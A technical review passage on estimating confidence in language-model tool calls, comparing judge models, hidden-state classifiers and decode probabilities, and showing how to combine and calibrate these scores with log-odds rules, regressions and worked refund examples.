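According to Willison (2026), in *Release*, Jev costs 4.2 cents per million input tokens, OpenAI's Decisions API costs 10 cents, and neither charges for output. A million judgements of 2,000 input tokens each would cost $84 with Jev and $200 with the Decisions API. An ordinary language model priced at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens would cost $3,500 if it wrote a 300-token analysis for each judgement.

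*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) gives a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds. One study that Tang and Zheng reviewed measured a median of 1.15 seconds for one question and 1.22 seconds for 17 sent together. Asking more questions about the same call therefore adds very little delay.

Almeida also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true only in that Jev never returns an answer outside the allowed set. It can still give a high probability to the wrong answer. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, TypeSafe trains Jev so that answers with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time, but whether the model achieves this needs to be tested.

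The answers can also depend on details that should not matter. In a test of how the names of yes/no options affect two open decision models, Laya's answers flipped 76.9% of the time and Open-Jev's flipped 19.5% of the time. Jev itself changed up to 1.33% of its decisions between two identical runs on 300 questions. Before relying on any of these models, a developer should rephrase the questions and options and check whether the scores change.

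### A refund 100 times too large

Eisele tested a small decision model, Tev1, on a refund. The request was "Refund exactly 19 cents for order 4712." The proposed call had the right order number but an amount of 1,900 cents, so it would have refunded €19 instead of €0.19.

Tev1 assessed whether the user wanted to look up an order, get a refund or do something else, and whether the proposed call matched the requested action. It gave the match a score of 0.936, above the 0.90 threshold Eisele had set for allowing a call, so the policy accepted the refund. The refund of 1,900 cents was also well below the application's 10,000-cent limit for automatic refunds.

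Most of the call was right. The function issues refunds, the order number matches, and 1,900 would be the correct amount for a request of 19 euros. A single question about the whole call lets these matches outweigh the one wrong argument, and the score of 0.936 does not show where the error is.

Narrower questions separate the parts:

| Question | In the request | In the call | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
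| Is this the right function? | A refund | A refund | Yes |
| Is this the right amount? | 19 cents | 1,900 cents | No |
| Is this the right order or account? | 4712 | 4712 | Yes |

The policy can then require every answer to pass. Averaging the scores would bring back the original problem. If the function and the order each scored 0.99 and the amount scored 0.75, the average would be 0.91, and the refund would pass a threshold of 0.90. Requiring every answer to pass would block the refund, because 0.75 is below the threshold. Separate answers also show what needs fixing, so the system can correct the amount or ask the user about it.

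A narrower question helps only if the judge can answer it, and a small model may still confuse cents with euros. If a model extracts "19" and "cents" from the request, ordinary code can convert the amount and compare it exactly with the amount in the call, so the model only has to read the request correctly.

Splitting a judgement into steps has improved accuracy on other tasks. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini check texts that a language model had written for a recruitment company. They compared a single overall question with instructions to extract each claim, check it against the source document and then reach a verdict. The step-by-step instructions raised accuracy from 80.5% to 88.1% on whether the text attributed facts correctly, and from 79.2% to 89.2% on whether the skills it mentioned were relevant. The gain was only 0.2 points for detecting exaggerated promises,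 which depends less on comparing claims with a source.

Accuracy fell on two other checks when the new instructions were stricter than the rules used to label the data. On the job details check, it dropped from 95.6% to 82.1%. Qi and colleagues attribute these drops to outdated labels, and a later review confirmed 67 of them. A developer who introduces narrower questions for tool calls may have to review the labels before concluding that the judge got worse.

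### Six scores compared on question answering

Alves and Vermeersch compared most of these judges on the same set of answers to questions, with no tool calls. The answers came from gemma-2-2b-it, a language model with 2 billion parameters, which got 81% of 10,705 questions right. About 98.5% of the questions came from SQuAD, where a given passage contains the answer. The rest came from TruthfulQA, where the model chooses from options that include common misconceptions.

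The best score came from a classifier on the model's hidden states. As a language model reads text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, 2,304 of them in this model. The classifier takes the list from the final layer at the last token, because only that position can draw on the whole question and answer. It then computes

Score = σ(w · z + b)

where z is the list after standardization, w holds one learned weight for each number, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier has only 2,305 parameters. Alves and Vermeersch trained it on 74,873 labelled answers. Fitting it took less than two minutes, after six hours on a graphics processor to generate the answers and collect the hidden states.

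They compared it with five other types of score:

- A text classifier reads the passage, question and answer through a separate embedding model, so it also works with closed models. The table shows a random forest, one of three versions.
- The token probability is the geometric mean over the tokens of the answer field.
- Laya answers the yes/no question "Is the answer given correct?"
- A language-model judge, which is the same small model in a separate request, writes a short reason and then a probability.
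- For the stated probability, the model adds a number to its own answer.

The last two columns of the table show coverage, the share of answers a system could accept while keeping the accepted ones at least 90% or 95% accurate.

| Score | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | Coverage at 90% | Coverage at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 85.5% | 62.1% |
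| Text classifier | 0.80 | 0.095 | 0.06 | 0.194 | 73.1% | 22.7% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.134 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| Language-model judge | 0.72 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated probability | 0.57 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0% | 0% |

The Brier score alone is not enough to identify the best method. The hidden-state classifier scores 0.16, the same as a constant score equal to the base rate would get. It separates right from wrong answers well, but its scores are too low, which cancels out that advantage. Recalibration lowers its Brier score to 0.09, the best of all the methods. Laya's probabilities, by contrast, are close to the observed accuracy, but some wrong answers are among its highest scores, and its coverage drops sharply when the target rises from 90% to 95%.

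Part of the classifier's miscalibration came from the labels. Each training question had one reference answer, while the SQuAD test questions had 1.7 on average, so some answers marked correct in the test would have been marked wrong in training. When Alves and Vermeersch graded the test answers against a single reference, the reliability error fell by about half, to 0.03. A classifier trained on tool calls could have the same problem if the training and test checkers use different rules.

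The token probability had an AUROC of 0.80 on the answer field alone, but 0.64 when averaged over the whole output. About four-fifths of the output's tokens belonged to the fixed format or to a second field with a longer answer, which the test didn't grade. The longer answer probably caused the drop, since leaving out the syntax barely changed the ranking on tool calls. Free text can be worded in many ways, so its token probabilities are a weak sign of whether the short answer is right. A tool call that contains an email body might have a similar problem.

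The hidden-state classifier still ranked answers fairly well on six other question-answering datasets, with 8,724 questions. Its average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.69 for the language-model judge and 0.68 for Laya. But the classifier's coverage at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%, even with a threshold chosen on the new answers, and no other score had coverage above 0.4%. The model answered only 65% of these questions correctly, which makes a 95% target harder to reach.

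These results do not show that hidden states beat a good judge. The judge was a 2-billion-parameter model grading its own answers, and Alves and Vermeersch expect its results to be a poor guide to larger judges. Unlike the two kinds of classifier, Laya had no training on the task. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, the judge scored 0.66 and the hidden-state classifier 0.62, a difference well within the margin of error.

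### Repeated identical scores

Another weakness of the language-model judge and the stated probability was their small range of distinct scores. Across 10,705 answers, the stated probability took only 8 values and the judge only 13.

When a judge gives many calls the same score, a system has few useful thresholds to choose from. If 6,000 calls score 0.95 and the next value up is 1.0, a threshold of 0.95 accepts all 6,000 and a threshold of 0.96 rejects them all, so no threshold can accept only the best half. In the study, the judge's coverage stayed at 0.5% whether the accuracy target was 90%, 95% or 97%. A threshold of 0.5 on the stated probability accepted almost every answer, and the accepted answers were 82% accurate, only slightly better than the 80% for all answers.

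Asking for a percentage with two decimal places may not help if the model still mostly outputs round numbers. An alternative is to average the possible numbers, weighted by their token probabilities. If a judge gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "80" a probability of 0.4, the average is 86, while the written answer would be 90. This method requires token probabilities, which many closed models don't return.

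Decision models have finer scales. Laya's scores are continuous, and Tang and Zheng report that Jev's probabilities move in steps of 0.01, from 0.01 to 1.00. Steps of that size are fine enough for a threshold of 0.90 but too coarse for an action that requires 99.9% certainty, because there is no value between 0.99 and 1.00.

### When the reasoning contradicts the verdict

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict can work through details such as units, but the probability of the verdict is then less useful, as it is for a tool call written after long reasoning. Qi and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1-mini wrote its output as JSON, it gave its verdict a probability above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases.

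The test used three public datasets, none of which contains tool calls. The task in SummEval is to judge whether a summary is consistent with a news article. The task in FEVER and SciFact is to judge whether evidence supports a claim, which is general in FEVER and scientific in SciFact. The verdict's token probability separated right from wrong verdicts no better than chance on two of the datasets, and worse than chance on the other.

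Their method, VERDI, looks for contradictions in the analysis instead. Its central measure is step-verdict alignment:

Alignment = steps that agree with the verdict / steps that reach a conclusion

Suppose a judge analyses the 1,900-cent refund. It concludes that the function is right, the order number is right and the amount is wrong, but then declares the call correct. Two of the three steps agree with the verdict, so the alignment is 0.67. The verdict token may still have a probability near 1, because that probability doesn't measure whether the steps agree with the verdict.

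VERDI also measures how one-sided the individual findings are and whether the passages the judge quotes appear in the source. It adds simple features such as the length of the analysis and how often words like "unclear" appear. A logistic regression fitted on labelled verdicts combines all of these measures into one score. The method needs no further model calls because it uses the analysis the judge has already written.

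| Dataset | AUROC of the verdict's token probability | AUROC of VERDI |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| FEVER | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| SciFact | 0.51 | 0.91 |

The results were less consistent on the recruitment texts. VERDI did better than the token probability at checking job details, with an AUROC of 0.92 compared with 0.71. The token probability did better at checking whether an attribution was present, with 0.91 compared with 0.81. On exaggerated promises, VERDI scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

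The method would need some changes for tool calls, because a call is wrong if even one argument is wrong. When a judge correctly rejects the refund because of its amount, two of its steps support the call and one counts against it, so its alignment is only 0.33 even though its reasoning is sound. A better rule would flag a verdict of "right" if any step found a mismatch, and a verdict of "wrong" if no step did.

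The check on quotations would also have to be stricter. VERDI accepts a quotation if at least 80% of it overlaps with the source. If the judge misquoted the request as "Refund exactly 19 euros for order 4712", six of the seven words (86%) would match, and the quotation would pass. For amounts, units, names and account numbers, the software should require an exact match.

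## Combining the two signals

A model might write a call with a decode probability of 0.95, and a judge might give that call only 0.60. The system needs one number to decide whether to run the call. Simple rules for combining these two scores give results from 0.57 to 0.97. The correct combined score depends on the base rate and on whether the two signals tend to fail on the same calls.

### Adding the log-odds

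We assume for now that both scores are calibrated and that 80% of all calls are right. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The base rate of 0.80 gives odds of 4, the decode score gives 19 and the judgement gives 1.5.

By Bayes' rule, each signal multiplies the base-rate odds by its likelihood ratio. This ratio is the number of times more often right calls get that score than wrong calls do. The decode score moves the odds from 4 to 19, so its ratio is 4.75. The judgement moves them from 4 down to 1.5, so its ratio is 0.375. If the two signals are independent given whether the call is right, both ratios apply in full:

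Odds = 4 × 4.75 × 0.375 = 7.125

Probability = 7.125 / 8.125 = 0.877

Independence here means that among correct calls, a high decode score doesn't make a high judgement more likely, and that the same is true among incorrect calls.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of a probability p, then:

L(combined) = L(decode) + L(judgement) − L(base rate)

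L(combined) = 2.944 + 0.405 − 1.386 = 1.963

This converts back to 0.877. The subtraction is necessary because each calibrated score already includes the base rate, so adding the two scores counts it twice.

Counting gives the same result. Suppose 800 of 1,000 calls are right. A decode score of 0.95 occurs for 47.5% of the right calls and 10% of the wrong ones. A judgement of 0.60 occurs for 15% of the right calls and 40% of the wrong ones.

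| Calls with | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode score 0.95 | 380 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Judgement 0.60 | 120 | 80 | 0.60 |
| Both | 57 | 8 | 0.877 |

Forgetting the subtraction gives 0.966, which is higher than either score. That can't be right, because a judgement of 0.60 is below the base rate and so counts against the call.

Multiplying the two scores gives 0.57, which is too low because the decode score and the judgement are two estimates of the same thing. If both signals were useless and always returned the base rate of 0.80, the product would be 0.64, while the log-odds rule would correctly return 0.80. Multiplication is appropriate when a judge gives separate probabilities that the function is right and that the amount is right. If the two are independent, their product is the probability that both are right.

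The rule extends to more than two signals. With n calibrated scores for the same call, the system adds their log-odds and subtracts the base rate's log-odds n − 1 times.

### Using the wrong base rate

The base rate has to come from the same kind of calls as the scores. If it came from a benchmark where only half the calls are right, its log-odds would be zero, and subtracting it would be the same as leaving out the subtraction. In the example, this mistake would raise the score from 0.877 to 0.966.

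Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, found a large effect of this kind on legal cases, without tool calls. The task was to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. A language model scored how strongly each paragraph of the facts pointed to a violation, and a pipeline combined the scores. The pipeline used a base rate of 89.8% from the training data, although only half of the 200 test cases were violations.

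| Model and method | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, one probability for the whole case | 0.197 | 0.158 | 0.830 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, combined paragraph scores | 0.451 | 0.457 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5, one probability for the whole case | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.851 |
| GPT-5.5, combined paragraph scores | 0.453 | 0.463 | 0.783 |

The pipeline more than doubled both the Brier score and ECE for both models, without improving the ranking. A plain average of the same paragraph scores kept ECE at 0.160 for Opus and 0.125 for GPT-5.5. Saka attributes the pipeline's worse scores to the mismatched base rate.

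The experiment only partly isolates that cause, because the pipeline also used Dempster–Shafer fusion, another way to merge evidence, which Saka found gives confident but wrong results on long chains of evidence. The number of signals also matters. Cases averaged 20 to 25 paragraphs, and with 20 signals the log-odds rule subtracts the base rate 19 times, so any error in the base rate is multiplied by 19. With just one decode score and one judgement, the error enters only once.

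### When both signals make the same mistakes

Two scores of 0.95 combine to 0.989 under the log-odds rule (19 × 19 / 4 = 90.25 to 1). The rule assumes that the judge is an independent check. If the judge only repeats the decode score, the second 0.95 adds no information, and the combined score should still be 0.95. In that case, a score of 0.989 would predict 11 errors in every 1,000 such calls, but there would be 50.

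Most real pairs fall between these extremes. In the 1,000 calls above, 380 right and 20 wrong calls have a decode score of 0.95. An independent judge that gives 0.95 to 47.5% of right calls and 10% of wrong ones would give it to about 180 of the 380 right calls and 2 of the 20 wrong ones. If the same requests mislead both models, so that the judge gives 0.95 to 6 of the 20 wrong calls instead of 2, the combined score should be 0.968.

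Some dependence is almost inevitable, because an ambiguous request is hard for any model. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem with several verifiers, which are models that score the same set of answers. A weighting method that assumes independent errors chose worse answers than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings, none of which involved tool calls. The paper's method finds better weights without any labels, but it needs at least three verifiers, so it doesn't work for a decode score and a single judge.

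A developer with labelled calls can check for dependence by separating the wrong calls from the right ones and seeing whether, within each group, the judgement tends to be higher where the decode score is higher. If there is a clear relation in either group, the log-odds rule will be too confident when the signals agree.

### Why the same model is a poor second opinion

A judge built on the model that wrote the call has the same parameters and training data, so it may well misinterpret a request in the same way. When it does, a high score from the judge adds little to a high decode score, because both come from the same mistake.

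Multiple-choice questions provide indirect evidence for this. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, had a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answer each question and a more compressed copy of the same model reread the question. They used disagreement between the copies as a sign of error. Disagreement detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.682 for the first copy's uncertainty. Adding disagreement to the first copy's confidence measures in a logistic regression raised the AUROC by 0.009, and by 0.003 for a model about three times as large.

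Showing the original model the same options in a different order worked better, with an AUROC of 0.732. A second reading can therefore help if it differs meaningfully from the first. The copies in this test answered the question again instead of judging a finished answer, so the test did not measure how much a real judge would add.

A separate model can also make the same errors if it reads the same bad information. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) describes a fact-checking system in which one model writes a verdict and a different model compares the claim with the retrieved passages. Dixit and Pandey examined 250 of the system's errors by hand and found that the most overconfident ones came from failed retrieval, often because the passages were about the wrong person or thing. Similarly, in a tool-using system, an earlier call might return the share price of the wrong company. The first model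 would copy that price into its order, and the second model would confirm that the two prices match.

A developer can reduce shared errors by choosing a judge from another model family, giving it information that the first model lacked, and leaving exact comparisons to ordinary code.

### Learning the weights from labelled calls

Combining signals raises two practical problems, which *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies as the main limitation of such methods: how to put the signals on a common scale and how much weight to give each. Logistic regression solves both with labelled calls. It keeps the form of the log-odds rule but learns the weights:

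L(score) = w₀ + w₁ × L(decode) + w₂ × L(judgement)

The log-odds rule is the special case in which w₁ and w₂ are both 1 and w₀ is minus the log-odds of the base rate. If the signals overlap, the regression gives them less weight. The table shows how this changes a call's combined score when both signals are 0.95. The weights in the middle row are invented for illustration.

| Relation between the signals | w₀ | w₁ | w₂ | Score |
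|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −1.39 | 1 | 1 | 0.989 |
| Partly shared errors | −0.42 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.968 |
| The judge repeats the decode score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

The regression also corrects raw scores that are consistently too high or too low, so the inputs don't need to be calibrated first.

**Interaction.** The basic formula gives the judgement the same weight for every call. In practice, a judge might be more useful when the decode probability is low, because the doubt may concern only harmless wording. An interaction term lets the weight vary:

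L(score) = w₀ + w₁ × D + w₂ × J + w₃ × D × J

Here D and J are the two log-odds minus the log-odds of the base rate, so a score equal to the base rate counts as zero. The judgement's weight is now w₂ + w₃ × D. A negative w₃ makes the judgement matter more when the decode score is low.

With few labelled calls, a regression can by chance fit a negative weight, so that a higher judgement lowers the estimated probability that a call is right. A developer can prevent this with a monotone constraint, which allows only weights of zero or more. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this constraint by writing each weight as ln(1 + eᵘ), which is positive for any value of u.

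The interaction term can make the judgement's weight negative, so the sign of that weight needs an additional check. Suppose w₂ is 0.6, w₃ is −0.2 and the base rate is 0.80. At a decode score of 0.99, D is 3.2 and the judgement's weight is 0.6 − 0.2 × 3.2 = −0.04, so a better judgement would slightly lower the score. Because the weight is linear in D, checking it at the lowest and highest decode scores the system allows is enough. The decode score's weight needs the same check.

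**Missing signals.** A judge may time out, or a provider may not return token probabilities. Dang and colleagues replace a missing stated confidence with 50 out of 100. When the base rate is 0.80, this counts as evidence against the answer. Under the log-odds rule, a decode score of 0.95 with a missing judgement set to 0.50 gives 0.826. Filling in the base rate instead leaves the score at 0.95, as it should.

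Filling in the base rate for a missing signal is not quite right with a fitted regression, because fitting on both signals together reduces the weight of each. With the invented weights above, a decode score of 0.95 and a filled-in judgement of 0.80 give only 0.92. It is safer to fit three regressions, one for both signals and one for each signal alone, and use the one that matches the available signals. If the judge fails more often on long or unusual requests, the developer should fit the decode-only regression on calls where the judge failed, since the base rate may be lower for those calls.

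### Averaging, taking the minimum and requiring both to pass

Simpler rules need no labelled calls. The table compares two of them with the log-odds rule and the invented weights, at a base rate of 0.80.

| Decode | Judgement | Log-odds rule | Fitted weights | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
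| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The average of two scores always lies between them, so it doesn't capture the extra evidence when they agree. If 80% of calls are right, a score of 0.70 is weak evidence that a call is wrong. Two such scores together are stronger evidence, but their average is still 0.70.

Averaging can still improve the ranking. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tested an equal-weight sum of two signals on seven reasoning models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. One signal was the model's stated confidence. The other compared how often the reasoning contained doubtful words such as "maybe" with how often the model checked its work. They standardised each signal, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that neither would dominate because of its scale. The sum had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.751 for the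 measure of doubt and 0.745 for stated confidence. When stated confidence was a poor signal, as with Qwen3 4B, the sum did worse than the measure of doubt alone. The sum is not a probability, so it would still need recalibration.

The minimum is more cautious, and the last row of the table shows where that helps. If the judge gives a refund 0.20 because the amount is 1,900 cents instead of 19, a high decode score should not override it. The log-odds rule gives the call 0.86, which is correct on average if its assumptions hold, but that average may include many calls where the judge gave a low score by mistake. The drawback of the minimum is that one bad judge can block many correct calls.

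Requiring both scores to pass a threshold lowers the error rate but also reduces coverage. Of the 400 calls with a decode score of 0.95 in the earlier example, 20 are wrong. If the system also requires a judgement of 0.95 from an independent judge, about 180 right calls and 2 wrong ones remain. The error rate falls from 5% to 1.1%, but the system holds back 200 right calls. If the judge merely repeats the decode score, all 400 calls pass, including the 20 wrong ones.

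A system can combine a fitted score with a separate veto. Dixit and Pandey accept a verdict only if the fitted probability is at least 0.60 and the verifier's own score is at least 0.55. For tool calls, such a veto would suit actions that are hard to undo.

### Steps for fitting and testing a combined score

1. Collect calls from the system that will use the score. Save the request, the call, the decode probability and the judgement as they stood before the call ran, and label each call right or wrong.
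2. Split the calls into a training set, a validation set and a test set. Keep rewordings of one request, and calls from one conversation, in the same set. Reserve some tools entirely for testing.
3. Limit every score to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 before taking log-odds, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite.
4. On the training set, fit a regression for each signal alone, one for both and one with the interaction term. Use weights of zero or more and a penalty on large weights.
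5. Compare their Brier scores on the validation set, and keep the simplest version that is about as good as the best.
6. Set the rule for missing signals, and check that the score never falls when either signal rises.
7. Run the chosen version once on the test set. Report AUROC, Brier score and smECE next to those of each recalibrated signal alone, and give separate results for the reserved tools.
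8. Repeat the process with fresh calls when the model, the judge, the prompts or the mix of requests changes.

The test set must be fresh because steps 4 and 5 try several versions, and the best one will look slightly better than it is on the data used to choose it. The single-signal comparison in step 7 shows whether the judge improves the scores enough to justify running it.

If the judge writes percentages, weighting the possible digits by their token probabilities gives the regression a finer scale. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses this weighting.

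The number of labels limits how complex the combination can be. Qi and colleagues kept their regression for judges to seven features so that it would not overfit on datasets as small as 500 examples. The formula with an interaction term has only four weights to learn.

### MICE, a learned combination tested on tool calls

No published study seems to have combined decode probability with a separate judge and tested the result on tool calls. Ye and colleagues measured decode probability and the same model's judgement of its call on the same requests, but they compared the two methods instead of combining them. The closest evidence comes from Subramani and colleagues' model-internal confidence estimators (MICE), which combine decode probability with a second signal from inside the model.

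That second signal is agreement between layers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces output. MICE also converts the state of every earlier layer into text and uses a separate language model to measure how similar each version is to the final call. When a user asked about rain in Sydney over the next five days, the fifth layer of a 32-layer model gave random fragments. Layer 31 gave most of the location and the number of days but named the function "weather", and the last layer named it `forecast_weather`. The idea is that a call that takes shape gradually may be more reliable than one that changes in the last few layers.

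A classifier then combines these similarities with the product of the token probabilities, excluding formatting tokens. Subramani and colleagues tried logistic regression and a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, which averages the trees' predictions and can learn interactions between the inputs without having them specified in advance.

The requests covered 50 APIs (sets of functions offered by outside services). For each of three Llama models, the classifier learned from 1,500 labelled calls, 30 per API. The validation and test sets had 750 requests each.

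Besides smECE, the study introduced expected tool-calling utility, which measures how much a system gains by using the score. Running a correct call earns 1 point, and not running a call earns nothing. Running a wrong call loses 1/9 of a point at low risk, 1 point at medium risk and 9 points at high risk. The system runs calls that score above 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 at those three risk levels. The table gives the average points per request, and the last column averages over the whole range of thresholds.

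| Model and score | smECE | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | All thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | | | |
| Raw decode probability | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 | 0.001 |
| Recalibrated decode probability | 0.039 | 0.356 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.118 |
| MICE, logistic regression | 0.037 | 0.356 | 0.055 | 0 | 0.125 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.040 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.144 |
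| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | | |
| Raw decode probability | 0.229 | 0.240 | −0.129 | −0.579 | −0.127 |
| Recalibrated decode probability | 0.032 | 0.239 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| MICE, logistic regression | 0.050 | 0.239 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.071 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.032 | 0.248 | 0.072 | 0.023 | 0.104 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | | | | | |
| Raw decode probability | 0.312 | 0.231 | −0.209 | −1.528 | −0.458 |
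| Recalibrated decode probability | 0.027 | 0.233 | 0 | 0 | 0.057 |
| MICE, logistic regression | 0.025 | 0.232 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.073 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.041 | 0.237 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.095 |

Recalibrating the decode probability was enough to fix its calibration, and MICE did not improve smECE further. The second signal instead improved utility. At high risk, the recalibrated probability had zero utility, the same as never running a call, while the random forest identified a few calls that were safe enough to run. The random forest's advantage was statistically significant for all three models at medium risk and for the two larger ones at high risk.

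These gains are small compared with what was possible. The low-risk results imply that Llama 3 8B got about 42% of the requests right, so a perfect confidence score would have reached 0.42 at every risk level. The random forest reached 0.100 at medium risk and 0.024 at high risk. Over 750 requests, the high-risk result amounts to 18 points, which could come from 27 right calls and one wrong one.

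The raw decode probability was badly overconfident here, but the same kind of product was underconfident on the BFCL tasks. The Llama models were much less accurate, and the labels came from the stricter exact-match rule. Weights learned on one model and one set of labels may therefore be wrong for a different model or different labels.

The study also tested the classifiers with some of the inputs removed. The next table shows the average utility over all thresholds.

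| Inputs and classifier | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode probability only, regression | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| Layer agreement only, regression | 0.108 | 0.061 | 0.071 |
| Both, regression | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Layer agreement only, forest | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Both, forest | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.095 |

With logistic regression, adding the second signal to the decode probability raised the average by only 0.005 to 0.016. The forest gained more from the same inputs, probably because it can learn that one layer matters only in combination with others. But the forest did very poorly with the decode probability alone, averaging between −0.012 and 0.010, so a flexible classifier is not automatically better.

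The best method also depended on the amount of training data. With 150 labelled calls or fewer, recalibrating the decode probability alone worked best. With 300, the random forest outperformed the decode probability recalibrated on all 1,500.

To test performance on unseen tools, Subramani and colleagues trained 50 versions of each classifier, leaving out a different API each time, and tested each version on the omitted API. The random forest's average utility fell from 0.144 to 0.096 for Llama 3 8B, from 0.104 to 0.073 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.095 to 0.049 for Llama 3.2 3B. This is about the same utility as a decode probability recalibrated on examples from every API. At high risk, the forest's utility became negative for all three models, as low as −0.068, so running no calls would have been better. Developers should not trust a learned combination with risky calls to a new tool until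 they have labelled examples for that tool.

Both of MICE's signals come from the model that wrote the call, so misreading the request can affect both. MICE also needs access to the model's internal states, which rules out closed models. The three Llama models date from 2024, and much stronger models now write tool calls, so the size of the gains may not carry over.

### Adding token probabilities to agreement between repeated calls

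A second study on tool calls, *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues, 2026), also tests a learned combination without a separate judge. The researchers had a model answer each request several times and trained a random forest to predict whether all the answers were right. They first gave the forest measures of how much the answers differed, then added token probabilities and finally hidden states. If the forest was too uncertain, the system replaced the call with "I don't know".

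The system's score is right calls minus wrong calls, divided by the total, so an "I don't know" counts as zero. For Llama-3.2-3B, the score averaged over the eight test sets was 0.36 without the filter, 0.43 with agreement alone and 0.48 with token probabilities added. Adding hidden states left it at 0.48. The largest gain from token probabilities was on requests that none of the available functions could satisfy, where the score rose from 0.04 to 0.22. On a set of Java calls, where the model was wrong more often than right, adding token probabilities lowered the score from 0.05 to 0.

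Part of this success may come from the similarity between the training and test requests. Broecker and colleagues trained the filter on requests that GPT-4.1-mini had reworded from four BFCL sets, with the functions and reference calls unchanged, and then tested it on the originals. The filter also improved results on APIGen, a different collection, from 0.34 to 0.53 using agreement and token probabilities. A filter trained on one model's calls usually worked only slightly worse on another's, so the weights may transfer between models better than MICE's did between tools.

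### Combined scores on other tasks

R2VC comes closest to combining a decode probability with a separate judge's score, although it checks facts and makes no tool calls. A language model writes 16 candidate verdicts on a claim, and a separate verifier model scores how well the retrieved passages support each one. A logistic regression then combines the chosen verdict's average token log-probability, its verifier score and five other features, such as the share of candidates that agree. Dixit and Pandey fitted the regression on 10,000 examples from the VitaminC dataset and also tested it on the FEVER dataset.

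On FEVER, the complete system had a Brier score of 0.083 and an ECE of 0.0125. Without the regression, these rose to 0.161 and 0.0312. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of combining signals, because the underlying language model alone had a Brier score of 0.095. The main tests also remove the whole regression, so they don't show how much the verifier added to the token probabilities.

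Dang and colleagues used a regression to combine token probability with stated confidence on multiple-choice questions about images. The regression also used the agreement between the two signals and two measures of how concentrated the token probabilities were. After fitting, they shifted all the scores up or down so that the average matched the model's accuracy, which doesn't affect the ranking.

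Combining the signals improved calibration in most cases but often did not improve the ranking of answers. On MMMU-Pro, a hard benchmark, InternVL3.5-8B had an ECE of 0.51 with token probability, 0.42 with stated confidence, and 0.02 with the combined score. But the AUROC fell from 0.70 with stated confidence alone to 0.60 when it was combined with token probability, which was no better than chance at 0.50. For MiniCPM-V-2.6, token probability ranked answers worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44, and the combined score reached only 0.46. Positive weights cannot reverse a signal that tends to rank wrong answers above right ones. Before requiring positive weights, a developer should check that each signal has an AUROC above 0.5 on the calls in question.

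*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) shows the reverse pattern. The researchers had a language model grade students' short science answers, estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and recalibrated every score in the same way.

| Score | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.218 | 0.096 |
| Stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.051 |
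| Agreement between repeated gradings | 0.186 | 0.029 |
| All three, random forest | 0.172 | 0.066 |
| All three plus similar past answers | 0.138 | 0.044 |

Combining all three signals gave a better Brier score than any of them alone, but a worse ECE than agreement alone. The biggest improvement, shown in the last row, came from adding a signal from outside the model, namely how mixed the human grades were for similar student answers. A tool-using system could try something comparable by recording how often calls failed on similar past requests. This record doesn't depend on the model's interpretation of the current request, so it is less likely to reflect the model's mistakes.

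## Turning scores into calibrated probabilities

A score that ranks calls well can still be wrong as a probability. For example, calls with a score of 0.95 might be right only 72% of the time. Recalibration can correct the probabilities without changing the ranking, using a map from raw scores to probabilities that a developer fits on labelled calls. In this example, the map would replace 0.95 with 0.72.

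In the MICE study, recalibrating the decode probabilities was enough to fix their calibration on tool calls. The published calibration tests of decision models cover text classification, search and similar tasks, but not tool calls.

### Three maps

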